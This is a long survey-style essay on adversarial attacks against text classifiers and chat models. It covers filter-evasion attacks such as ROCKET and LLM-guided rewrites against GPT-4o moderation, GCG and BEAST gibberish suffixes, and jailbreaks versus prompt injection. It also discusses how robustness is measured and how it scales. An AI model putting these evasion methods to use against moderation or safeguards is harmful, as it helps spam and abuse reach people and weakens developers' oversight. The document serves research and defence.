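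In one comparison of image classifiers that the paper reproduces, a defence was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation works for text. When Hauser and colleagues repeated a real attack throughout training on AG News, ordinary accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while their success rates imply that accuracy under TextFooler rose by 46.6 points, from about 14% to 61%. The break-even share is therefore 1.8 / (1.8 + 46.6), or about 3.7%. If a smaller share of a news service's stories were attacked, it would make more mistakes with the defence than without it. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for spam, where blocking an important email does more harm than letting an advertisement through.

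### What spammers and abusive users need

Four years later, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) made a similar complaint about research on text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They distinguished four uses of adversarial examples: exposing security problems, evaluating how a model copes with unusual input, explaining its decisions, and providing extra training data. Small changes make sense for training data, which needs natural text with a reliable label, but someone posting abuse only needs to get past the filter and be understood by the victim, so a visible change such as "foo1ish" for "foolish" is enough.

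Most attack papers claimed to reveal security problems but tested on film reviews. Of eleven that Chen and colleagues list, only three included a task such as detecting fake news or hate speech. Chen and colleagues also objected that the usual attacks needed the classifier's probabilities, hundreds of queries and some expertise in language processing, whereas a filter on a social network normally shows a user only whether a post went through. They therefore ranked fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries as the attacker's main goals, and put small changes and good grammar second. They still gave fluency some weight, because spam and fake news get more response when they read naturally.

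To test attacks under these conditions, they assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets covering five security tasks. (A different dataset, of harmful requests for chat models, was published under the same name in 2023.) They also wrote a deliberately simple attack, ROCKET, using rules gathered from real users' posts, practitioners and earlier papers. ROCKET first adds distracting words to the beginning or end of the text. It then changes randomly chosen words by inserting a space or stray character, deleting a letter, swapping two letters or replacing one, until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

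The table shows attack success rates against BERT when each attack saw only the predicted label. DeepWordBug ran at the stronger of two settings.

| What the classifier detects | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news | 0.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Satirical news | 2.9% | 30.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Unverified product reviews | 9.0% | 43.0% | 12.4% | 38.7% |
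| Computer-generated reviews | 18.2% | 94.6% | 68.8% | 97.2% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 10.4% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 12.5% | 40.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Sensitive information in emails | 23.9% | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| Sensitive financial information | 17.4% | 92.4% | 77.6% | 82.0% |

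TextFooler, which had fooled BERT on most film reviews, did badly on all of these tasks. Without the classifier's probabilities, it can't identify which words matter, and BERT was also very accurate on them before any attack.

ROCKET had the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets, while BERT-Attack led on five. But ROCKET needed fewer queries and better preserved the harmful meaning. On the tweets, it used about 19 queries per text, against 139 for BERT-Attack. Three annotators rated whether the harmful meaning had survived on a scale from 0 to 2. For toxic texts, ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. BERT-Attack often got an insult past the filter by changing it into text that was no longer insulting. PWWS had the same weakness, and in one crude tweet it changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic".

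Defences built against synonym substitution did not help much either. Chen and colleagues tried rare-word replacement, which restored the correct label for 85% of the tweets altered by TextFooler but only 13% of those altered by ROCKET.

Still, the spam results suggest that simple attacks don't defeat every filter. DeepWordBug had worked well against a recurrent network that detected spam, but it failed against BERT when BERT returned only labels. BERT mislabelled 0.7% of the unaltered SpamAssassin emails. If those mistakes fall evenly on spam and legitimate mail, a spammer would do better to send a variety of unaltered messages than to run TextFooler on a chosen one. Old email collections may also be unusually easy to classify. The Enron dataset, for example, takes its spam and legitimate mail from different sources.

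For toxic texts, ROCKET appends the word "peace" 180 times to tweets that average only 14 words. This is an extreme form of the 2004 good word attack, and a rule against repeated words would stop it. Chen and colleagues tested only BERT's base version, so their results are weak evidence about other filters. Their question about the attacker's goals has stayed relevant longer than their attack.

### Four changes that "scale" lumps together

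OpenAI released its chat model ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about a week before Chen and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. At least four things changed next, and the size of the new models alone explains none of them, although people often cite it as the cause.

**One model does many tasks.** A single test set can measure how well a sentiment classifier does its one job, but no single test set defines what counts as a mistake for a chat model, which translates, writes code and answers medical questions. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty of securing such models to this generality. Defences are also harder to judge, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. A tester therefore has to check that a defence preserves all the model's abilities, not just its accuracy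 on film reviews. Attackers can also target the abilities themselves, for example to obtain dangerous knowledge that a sentiment classifier could not provide.

**The output is text.** The word "negative" harms nobody until a person or a program acts on it, whereas a paragraph of text can be harmful in itself. There are also far more possible outputs. A model with BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens could write about 10⁴⁴⁸ different answers of 100 tokens. As Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, set out, a language model gives each of them a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

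p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

Here x is the input and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. A classifier normally gives the same input the same label every time, but most chat services pick each token partly at random, so the same input can produce a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. If an input has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

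**Instructions and data share one input.** Fine-tuning fixes a BERT classifier's task in its weights, so nothing written in a review can change that task. A chat model gets its task from its input, and any email or web page it has to summarise is in the same token sequence as the instructions. The model has to distinguish the two. Somebody who controls only the web page may therefore influence what the model does, which matters most when the model can also send messages or use other software.

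**Almost anyone can use a chat model.** An attacker who wanted to fool a review classifier usually had to find one first. ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million users two months after its launch. With so many users, some people find even rare failures and can post them online. Researchers collected 666 jailbreak prompts, texts meant to get a chat model past its safeguards, from four online sources in six months.

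The 2019 experiment with GPT-2 helps separate these changes from the growth in model size. The smallest GPT-2 was about as large as BERT, yet Wallace and colleagues could make it write racist text because it generated text. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters that returned only "positive" or "negative" would raise much the same security question as BERT. Size mattered indirectly, by making models good enough at many tasks that companies connected them to other software and millions of people wanted to use them.

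The four changes can also occur separately. A company that uses a large language model only to sort its incoming email faces little risk from curious members of the public. But strangers write those emails, so the mixing of instructions and data is still a problem.

### A classifier and a chat model side by side

Two kinds of attack on chat models should be treated separately because the user has a different role in each. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get output that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf.

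| | Sentiment classifier | Chat model: jailbreak | Chat model: prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who can edit a review | The user | A third party whose text the model reads |
| Goal | A wrong label | Forbidden output | An action or disclosure that the user did not authorise |
| Permitted input | A given review with a few words changed and the same meaning | Any text | Any text in the part of the input that the attacker controls |
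| Test of success | The label changes | A person or another model judges the output harmful | The action or disclosure takes place |
| Victim | Whoever relies on the label | Anyone the output helps to harm | Usually the user |

Schwinn and colleagues give a general definition of robustness that shows where the old approach fails. For a model f and an input x, the worst case is

max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′))

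C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use instead of x, and d measures how far the output has moved. For a sentiment classifier, C(x) contains the reviews similar enough to the original, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. For a jailbreak, C(x) contains every possible text, and there is no agreed formula for d.

The restriction on C(x) existed because a classifier's correct label depends on the input. Rando and colleagues point out that this reason does not apply to jailbreaks, because the developer wants the model never to produce certain outputs, whatever the user types.

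The dispute over whether TextFooler's sentences kept their meaning, for example when "baffling" replaced "riveting", therefore has no direct counterpart for jailbreaks. A similar dispute arises over whether a model's answer is really harmful, but testers can't settle it by measuring the answer's similarity to an original text.

### Threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities

By August 2023, enough work had appeared for a survey. Maximilian Mozes, who had earlier compared human and machine attackers on film reviews, wrote it with three colleagues. Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues (2023), in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, divide the subject into three parts that form a loop:

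1. Threats come mostly from what a model can write, such as phishing emails, malware and misinformation.
2. Prevention measures try to block the threats. Developers train the model to refuse, filter its output, or hire people to look for failures before release.
3. Vulnerabilities are the gaps that these measures leave. Jailbreaks and prompt injection belong here, and they bring the original threats back.

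A threat in this sense does not require the model to make an error. In one demonstration that the survey describes, OpenAI's models wrote personalised phishing emails to 600 British members of parliament, each based on the member's Wikipedia article. The author did not measure whether the emails would have deceived anybody. But a model that writes a fluent phishing email on request has done what the user asked, so the term "misclassification" does not describe the problem.

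The loop fits jailbreaks better than prompt injection. A jailbreak makes sense only if the developer has tried to forbid something. An email assistant with no safety training could still follow a stranger's planted instruction, because it mixes instructions with data.

Kleinberg and colleagues discuss adversarial examples in a chapter of their survey called "Safety concerns prior to LLMs". They repeat the complaint of Gilmer and colleagues that most research on them dealt with unrealistic scenarios. Despite the chapter's title, much of it covers adversarial examples against large language models (LLMs), which remained vulnerable to them. The problem was still unsolved when researchers turned their attention to attacks that, according to the survey, involved much more human effort.

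The new field was also much less settled. Of the research papers the survey discusses, 27 of 36 on threats had passed peer review, compared with 20 of 42 on prevention measures and 3 of 15 on vulnerabilities. Part of the gap is due to how recent the papers on vulnerabilities were.

Work in the older style continued alongside the newer work. In *Adversarial natural language processing*, Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025) still sort attacks by whether they change characters, words or sentences. As an example of a word change that keeps the overall meaning, they replace "excellent" with "terrible" in "The product is excellent". This reverses the meaning, so a classifier that changed its label would be right. The example repeats a mistake that Morris and colleagues had described five years earlier.

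### Is the new problem harder?

Rando and colleagues think that a decade of research on small changes to inputs made slow progress, and that research on language models may make even less because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They apply this argument to six areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and attacks on training data.

Their argument about definitions starts with the fact that "harmful" has no formal meaning. Some successful attacks are also trivial. If a user supplies a harmful text and the model repeats it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing. Attackers can also now retrain a model or remove parts of it if its weights are public. This matters when the attacker wants information that the model contains. It would be pointless against a classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers.

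For text, Rando and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast with the past. They describe the old problem mainly through images, for which a rule such as "change no pixel by more than 8/255" was at least precise. Text classifiers never had such a rule, so researchers could not agree on how many attacks had really succeeded. Chat models made this problem of definition worse and moved it from the input to the output, where researchers must decide what counts as harmful.

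To explain why the problem is hard to solve, Rando and colleagues stress that text is discrete, which makes gradients less useful. That can't be the whole explanation, because TextFooler also worked on discrete text and still fooled BERT on most film reviews. TextFooler could track its progress by the probability of the correct label, which fell as the attack got closer to success. An attacker on a chat model has no such number for harm, so an automatic attack has to optimize a substitute that may not match what the attacker wants. This also makes defense harder, since adversarial training needs an attack to train against.

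The argument about evaluation is the most convincing. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several ways in which this goes wrong:

- Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when it contains nothing harmful.
- An attacker may be able to fool the judge too.
- If a defence filters outputs with a model much like the judge, it can score almost perfectly and still miss everything that the judge misses.

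Human review doesn't fully solve the problem, since a non-expert can't tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Prompt injection is easier to score. If an attacker wants an assistant to send an email, a tester can check whether it did, although building a realistic test environment is expensive.

Experiments are also difficult to repeat, because companies change their models and filters without announcing it. Schwinn and colleagues mention a 2023 attack that worked on several commercial models, but some of them resisted it soon afterwards. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or had added a filter for that attack. Commercial text classifiers had the same problem, but most research on BERT used public models that anyone could download and test again.

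Rando and colleagues also set out four views opposed to their own.

One explanation is that the field looks worse only because it has finally taken on real security problems. Researchers could limit jailbreaks to a fixed number of changed words and get tidy results, but they have mostly chosen not to. Gilmer and colleagues asked for something close to this in 2018.

Others argue that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than fixing a classifier, because a chat model only has to avoid certain content in every context, while an image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so a developer can't easily specify what the model must never write.

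A more practical objection is that companies may not need a perfectly robust model if several layers of protection make failures rare. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but argue that secret, complicated systems are hard for outsiders to test and that hidden weaknesses have led to serious security failures before.

Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may be harder than older ones to break with an average attack, but they see hardly any improvement against the strongest attacks. The difference matters because these models are open to the public, and a system that stops 99.9% of attempts still lets through 1,000 in a million.

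This last exchange exposes a weakness in their thesis, because without a reliable way to measure robustness, nobody can show that it has failed to improve. Their evidence supports the claim that the field can't tell how much progress it is making against the strongest attacks. It gives much weaker support to the harsher claim in the paper's full title, that there isn't any progress. The title of an earlier version, from 2025, said only that the problems were getting harder to solve and evaluate.

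### Do people still beat automated attacks?

In research on images, automated attacks were much stronger than those people devised, but Rando and colleagues report that human experts find the strongest attacks on language models. Schwinn and colleagues report the same and conclude that automated tests make models look safer than they are.

Both papers cite the same 2024 study for this claim, so they are not independent evidence. That study tested that year's models, defences and automatic attacks, and neither paper adds a later comparison. Schwinn and colleagues note that many automatic attacks already used one language model to attack another, so they should get stronger as language models do. The claim is sound for 2024, but it doesn't establish that people are still ahead of automatic attacks at the end of 2026.

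The division between human and automatic attacks was already blurred in 2024, when another group combined human-designed prompts with an automatic search and succeeded on nearly 100% of attempts.

In the experiment on text classifiers by Mozes and colleagues, crowdworkers preserved a review's sentiment less often than TextFooler did, but they could replace only single words, a task that suited a program able to try hundreds of synonyms. A person attacking a chat model can write anything and change the whole approach after a refusal. So the human advantage in 2024 may have come partly from the rules of the task, not only from weak search methods.

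### Smaller problems that researchers can measure

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached most of the same diagnosis, but they focus on a remedy. They want researchers to break the problem into parts with simple, reproducible and measurable objectives.

Current tests mix the question of what a developer wants the model to do with the question of whether an attacker can make it do something else. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness. But the developer may never have trained the model to avoid this, and the model may reproduce such text for ordinary users who aren't attacking it. In that case, the benchmark records a design choice as a security flaw. Combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in one score makes the result even harder to interpret.

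Researchers have suggested testing narrower kinds of harm. If the forbidden behaviour is using slurs, for example, a simple check of the output can replace most of the work of a language-model judge. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing, so the simpler check would have removed a large source of error.

A second suggestion is to train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to one hidden input, and have the attacker try to extract the key. This restores a check that image researchers had relied on. An attacker who may change an image without limit can swap in a picture of something else, so an attack that fails even then must be faulty. When an attack on an ordinary chat model fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. If the model has a secret key, the tester knows that a successful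 input exists, so a failure shows that the search missed it.

Schwinn and colleagues also want public rankings under common rules, and more research on open models, including small ones with about seven billion parameters. They ask companies to keep fixed versions of commercial models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

They raised the main objection to their own argument: real attackers face a whole system, with filters and monitoring around the model, and a defence that does well on a simplified task may create false confidence. For example, defences for image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes sometimes failed when the colours or weather in the image changed. They also conceded that models might improve so fast that results from simplified tests would soon be obsolete, and that filters on a model's inputs and outputs had already shown strong results. They promised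 to review their argument after a year or more.

The disagreement with Gilmer and colleagues is smaller than it looks. In 2018 they objected that researchers had presented a toy problem as a security problem. Schwinn and colleagues openly propose toy problems as a way to improve attack methods and compare results. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that a paper may expose a real vulnerability or study a well-defined problem for the sake of understanding, but that authors should state which they are doing. It is still uncertain whether solutions to toy problems will carry over to the real one, and the digit classifier that failed when the image background changed is a reason for caution.

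Text classification meets most of these requirements. People can agree on the correct labels in advance, a program can count the errors, and the same test works on a model of any size. Researchers therefore still use it as a measurable stand-in when they study how scale affects robustness.

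## Whether larger models resist attack better (2020 to 2026)

BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, and some later Transformers have more than a thousand times as many. In 2020, researchers began to suggest that larger models might understand text better and so be less likely to be fooled by a typo or an odd synonym. The evidence since then is mixed, partly because newer models differ from BERT in their training as well as their size.

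### Early signs of improvement

Garg and Ramakrishnan noticed that BERT withstood their attacks better than two older networks, and suggested its size and pretraining as possible reasons. After BAE replaced words in film review sentences from MR, BERT still labelled 44.1% of them correctly, compared with 24.2% for an LSTM and 20.8% for a convolutional network. BERT did best on six of the seven datasets tested.

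However, BAE takes its replacement words from BERT, and Garg and Ramakrishnan suspected that such words have little effect on a BERT classifier. TextFooler takes its synonyms from a separate table, and BERT came first against it on only three of the seven datasets. On Amazon reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 96% to 30%, while the convolutional network's fell from 82% to 42%.

The next encouraging result came from ChatGPT. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested it on AdvGLUE, whose examples had mostly fooled several BERT-style models and passed a check by human readers. ChatGPT had no API yet, so the test covered only 576 examples from five tasks. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the models on these tasks, and most models received only an instruction, such as to label a sentence positive or negative. The table shows error rates averaged over the five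 tasks, with the model sizes listed in the paper.

| Model | Parameters | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 53.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 435 million | 55.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 51.0% |
| OPT | 66 billion | 54.5% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 57.6% |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 42.0% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 43.5% |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 29.9% |

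ChatGPT made the fewest errors on every task, but it still misclassified 39.9% of the film review sentences. It also labelled two questions about translation as having the same meaning, although only one of them, which was full of typos, mentioned Bengali.

Size does not explain how the models ranked. BLOOM did worse than random guessing, with exactly the same error rate on each task as GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. This would happen if both models gave every text in a task the same label. The three OpenAI models are listed at the same size, but ChatGPT made far fewer errors than the other two, so its training is a more likely explanation than its size.

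Wang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they match the share of all examples that each model got wrong. ChatGPT's 18.0% on pairs of questions, for example, is 14 out of 78. The figures therefore include mistakes the model would also have made on the original texts. *DecodingTrust* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, also measured accuracy on the matching unaltered texts, so readers can separate the effect of the attack from ordinary mistakes.

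Both tests also reused old examples, none of which had been designed to fool ChatGPT in particular. Such examples can make a model look much safer than it is, as they did with BERT after A2T training.

### The same design at many sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of size from most other differences between models and ran a fresh attack on each one. They used Pythia, a family of language models that share one design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, and compared it with Qwen2.5, a stronger family from Alibaba. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a classification head, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 labelled examples. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 billion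 to 14 billion.

There were six tasks:

- Spam and IMDB: recognise spam emails and positive film reviews.
- Helpful and Harmless: choose the more helpful, or the more harmless, of two conversations with an AI assistant.
- PasswordMatch and WordLength: decide whether two passwords match, or which of two words is longer. Only the Pythia models did these.

All three attacks only add tokens to the end of the text. The simplest, RandomToken, adds ten random tokens and tries again with ten new ones, up to 1,280 times. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds ten tokens, but improves them step by step. Like HotFlip, it uses the gradient to find promising replacements, runs the model on them and keeps the best. BEAST needs no gradient and builds a string of 25 tokens with beam search.

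In one example, GCG added gibberish, including "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched", to an automatic email about a failed download. The email looks bizarre, but it still isn't spam. The attacks therefore avoid most of the dispute over whether the changes alter a text's meaning. Howe and colleagues also checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand for four of the tasks. In the other two, added words cannot change the correct answer.

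Howe and colleagues chose classification because a program can tell whether a label is wrong, whereas a person has to judge whether a chat model's answer is harmful. They also chose it because small models can classify well enough to be compared fairly with large ones. Before any attack, the smallest Pythia model labelled at least 98.0% of the emails correctly, and the largest at least 99.0%. In their one test on text generation, they counted how often Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 55.6% of them, and the largest 98.1%. Only the models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90%, so a study of refusals alone would have had to leave out most of the size range.

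On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model but on less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, however, its success rate was higher against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference.

The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Larger versions were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the trend on Helpful was unclear. Size mattered less overall than in the Pythia family. The range of sizes was narrower, and Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, also reduced the differences.

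Howe and colleagues concluded that size alone does not guarantee robustness. A researcher who tested only film reviews, the most popular test in the BERT years, would have concluded that size greatly reduces the problem. Howe and colleagues did not test word substitutions, but they mention a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues that found larger models resisted them somewhat better.

In the test on refusals, each increase in model size improved resistance to attack. Unlike the classifiers, these models had gone through safety training. Howe and colleagues think larger models learned more from this training, and their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation.

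### What attackers and defenders get for more computation

Attackers gained much more reliably from extra computation than defenders gained from size. Howe and colleagues describe the relation with the formula

log₁₀ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] = a log₁₀ κ + b

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ the computation spent on the attack, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. While ρ is small, it is roughly proportional to κᵃ. If a is 0.5 (an invented value), an attacker who succeeds on 1% of texts has to spend four times as much to succeed on 2%. A lower a means that extra computation gains the attacker less.

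To compare sizes fairly, the researchers measured κ as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. By this measure, a was usually lower for larger models, but there were exceptions. For example, BEAST attacks on the Pythia spam filters gained more from extra computation when the filter was larger.

The next experiment added adversarial training. In each round, a program attacks the current classifier with GCG and adds 200 new attacked texts to a pool. It then trains the classifier on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and the rest from the ordinary training data. The attack increases from 8 search steps to 64 over the rounds, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops finding texts that fool the classifier.

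On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. Training BERT with A2T had reduced TextFooler's success rate far less. The two results are only loosely comparable, because a classifier can probably learn to ignore gibberish at the end of a text more easily than it can learn to handle unfamiliar synonyms anywhere in it.

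Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach the same robustness. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and the total computation was higher. The training helped large and small models in proportion, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on attacks they had not seen:

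- Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, which is weaker, and size made no difference to how well this protection carried over.
- Training against random tokens gave some protection from GCG, but mainly to small models. GCG's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%.
- When GCG put its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection. Small ones improved more slowly, and some stopped improving.
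- When the tokens came at the start of the text, no model of any size was reliably protected.

The last result comes from a single training run per model, because that attack takes a lot of compute. It suggests that the classifiers had learned to respond to the position of the gibberish as much as to the gibberish itself. An attacker who knows this can move the gibberish to the front.

### Who gains when both sides double their spending

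Suppose a defender has spent an amount D on adversarial training, and an attacker needs an amount A to reach a success rate of 2% on a text. Howe and colleagues plotted A against D on logarithmic scales, where a straight line with slope s means that

A is proportional to Dˢ

In the tests, s was below 1 at every model size. If s is 0.5, for example, and the defender doubles their computation, D, the attacker needs 2⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.41 times as much computation to keep the success rate at 2%. If the attacker also doubles their computation, the success rate rises. The defender has to quadruple D to double the computation the attacker needs. After ten doublings of D, the defender is using 1,024 times the original amount, while the attacker needs only 32 times theirs.

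By this measure, the attacker has the advantage at any fixed model size. The slope favored the attacker even more when the classifier had not been trained against the attack. But the lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome a given amount of adversarial training. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues consider this a long-run possibility, since none of their models had reached that point.

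The prediction needs some caution because every step of these attacks runs the target model, and running a larger model takes more computation. The attacker would need some of the extra computation even if the larger model were no harder to fool, and the defender needs the same extra computation for every ordinary text. The comparison also sets the defender's computation for training, which happens once, against the attacker's computation for each text. On the other hand, the defender in this comparison trained on GCG's examples, and Howe and colleagues note that adding noise inside the network, as FreeLB does with embeddings, might be a defence that takes less computation. That could shift the balance towards the defender.

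They also considered filtering out improbable text. In a small test on 21 texts, a BEAST attack made the most improbable passage even less probable in only two, because ordinary emails and conversations also contain improbable passages. A filter strict enough to catch the attacks would have rejected many normal texts.

### Newer versions of the same model

Most people who use a large language model as a classifier use whatever version a company offers rather than choosing its size, and they might expect the next version to be harder to fool. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested this on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as well as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They gave each model an instruction and a text to label, sometimes with three solved examples, then replaced one or more of these parts with altered ones. The altered texts came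 from AdvGLUE, and the altered instructions came from another collection, built by running attacks such as TextBugger and BERT-Attack on smaller models.

Researchers found no steady improvement in robustness across successive model versions. On one natural language inference task, three successive versions of GPT-4o scored 88.9%, 88.1% and 83.0% when the instruction was altered. Larger Llama models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Newer 32-billion-parameter Qwen models lost a larger share of their accuracy than their predecessors in 11 of 15 comparisons.

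Some of the worst scores have little to do with robustness. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 labelled only 18.9% of unaltered film review sentences correctly, while the versions before and after it scored 87.4% and 74.2%. Random guessing would score about 50%. Liu and colleagues found that its answers often didn't follow the required format. Some Llama and Qwen models had a similar problem with the label "not entailment", because the test allowed only one token for the answer and the Llama tokenizer splits that label into five.

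GPT-4's score depended far more on the version tested than on the attack, which altered the instruction. On MultiNLI with solved examples, four versions scored 87.1%, 83.7%, 85.9% and 68.5% with the normal instruction, and 87.7%, 82.7%, 85.0% and 65.2% with the altered one. The attack lowered a version's score by at most 3.3 percentage points, while the best and worst versions differed by 18.6 points even without an attack. Altered instructions are also an unlikely threat to a real classifier, because the operator normally writes the instruction and the attacker supplies only the text.

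The study's more useful finding is that training a chat model to resist jailbreaks can unintentionally make it a worse classifier. Of the three GPT-3.5 versions, the one with the worst classification scores resisted jailbreaks best. To test for a connection, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 safety examples. It became better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but worse at three of the classification tasks.

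Users may not notice such a change. In weekly tests during early 2024, GPT-3.5's accuracy abruptly fell on some tasks and rose on others in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the default to a newer version. GPT-4's scores hardly changed over the same period.

### Typos and synonyms against newer models

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) attacked GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used as filters for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. The first attack tried was an existing one that asks a language model for typos, synonyms or a paraphrase, without telling it why the target chose its label. It fooled each model on at most about 1% of texts.

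Their own attack uses four copies of a language model and has access only to the target's labels, not its probabilities. The first copy explains why the target assigned its label, and the second turns this explanation into instructions for a rewrite. The third rewrites the text, and the fourth checks whether the result is still similar to the original. If the attempt fails, the process repeats with that information for up to eight more rounds.

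| Text to be disguised | Success against GPT-4o | Success against Llama 3 | Unguided edits against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% | 1.0% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
| Spam (second dataset) | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0.0% |

Each attack on GPT-4o cost about seven cents. The attacker does not need to know which model the filter uses. When GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and Llama 3 was the target, the attack still succeeded on 48% to 93% of texts, depending on the task.

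These rates are probably too high because a language model, not a person, judged whether the rewritten text was similar to the original. In a simpler version of the attack, many of the successful rewrites against Llama 3 were much shorter and kept only fragments of the original message, yet the Llama model used to check them gave them high scores. A rewrite can also remove the insult from a hateful comment or turn a false statement into a true one, which makes the new label correct. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the stricter judge, though this check is still automatic.

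The gap between the columns is harder to dismiss, and it shows that simple edits made at random had become nearly useless against these two models. But their failure is weak evidence that edits chosen by a search would also fail, as TextFooler's results against BERT had shown.

Classic search-based attacks still have some effect on modern models of moderate size. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) ran BAE and DeepWordBug on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice exam questions. Both attacks lowered accuracy moderately, and BAE's word replacements usually lowered it more than DeepWordBug's typos. That reverses the order found in 2017, when HotFlip's letter edits were far more effective than its word swaps.

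BERT is still as easy to fool as before. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to propose replacement tokens, rewarding it whenever BERT's confidence in the correct label fell. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on natural language inference to about 2% with no more than 20 queries per text, whereas TextFooler had needed hundreds on many datasets. In one example, BERT was 92% confident that the first sentence implied the second, but it classified the relation as neutral once the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g".

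### A flawed argument works better than a synonym

The newest of these tests concerns Jev, a language model from the company TypeSafe built only for classification. Jev receives a text and a question with fixed answers, and returns a probability, one of the options or a level on a scale. For *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 862 such questions, on topics such as customer support and content moderation, and attacked Jev in twelve ways. In most of the attacks, another language model proposed changes, checked how they affected Jev's answer and tried again.

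They took more care than most earlier studies to count only real errors. They attacked a question only if Jev had answered it correctly, and discarded 28% of the altered texts because a review by language models found that the correct answer might have changed. Jev's answers vary slightly, so they also sent the unaltered questions repeatedly. Only 0.17% of the repeats were wrong.

The table shows how often eight kinds of change turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Hu and colleagues then tested eight similar models with public weights on the texts they had found by attacking Jev, without searching for new ones. The last column shows the lowest and highest rates among those eight models.

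| Change | Jev | Eight public models |
|---|---|---|
| New order of the answer options | 2.4% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Paraphrase | 8.0% | 5.3% to 13.6% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2% to 10.4% |
| Edited characters | 24.1% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| Somebody's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 53.8% to 90.8% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 47.5% to 87.1% |
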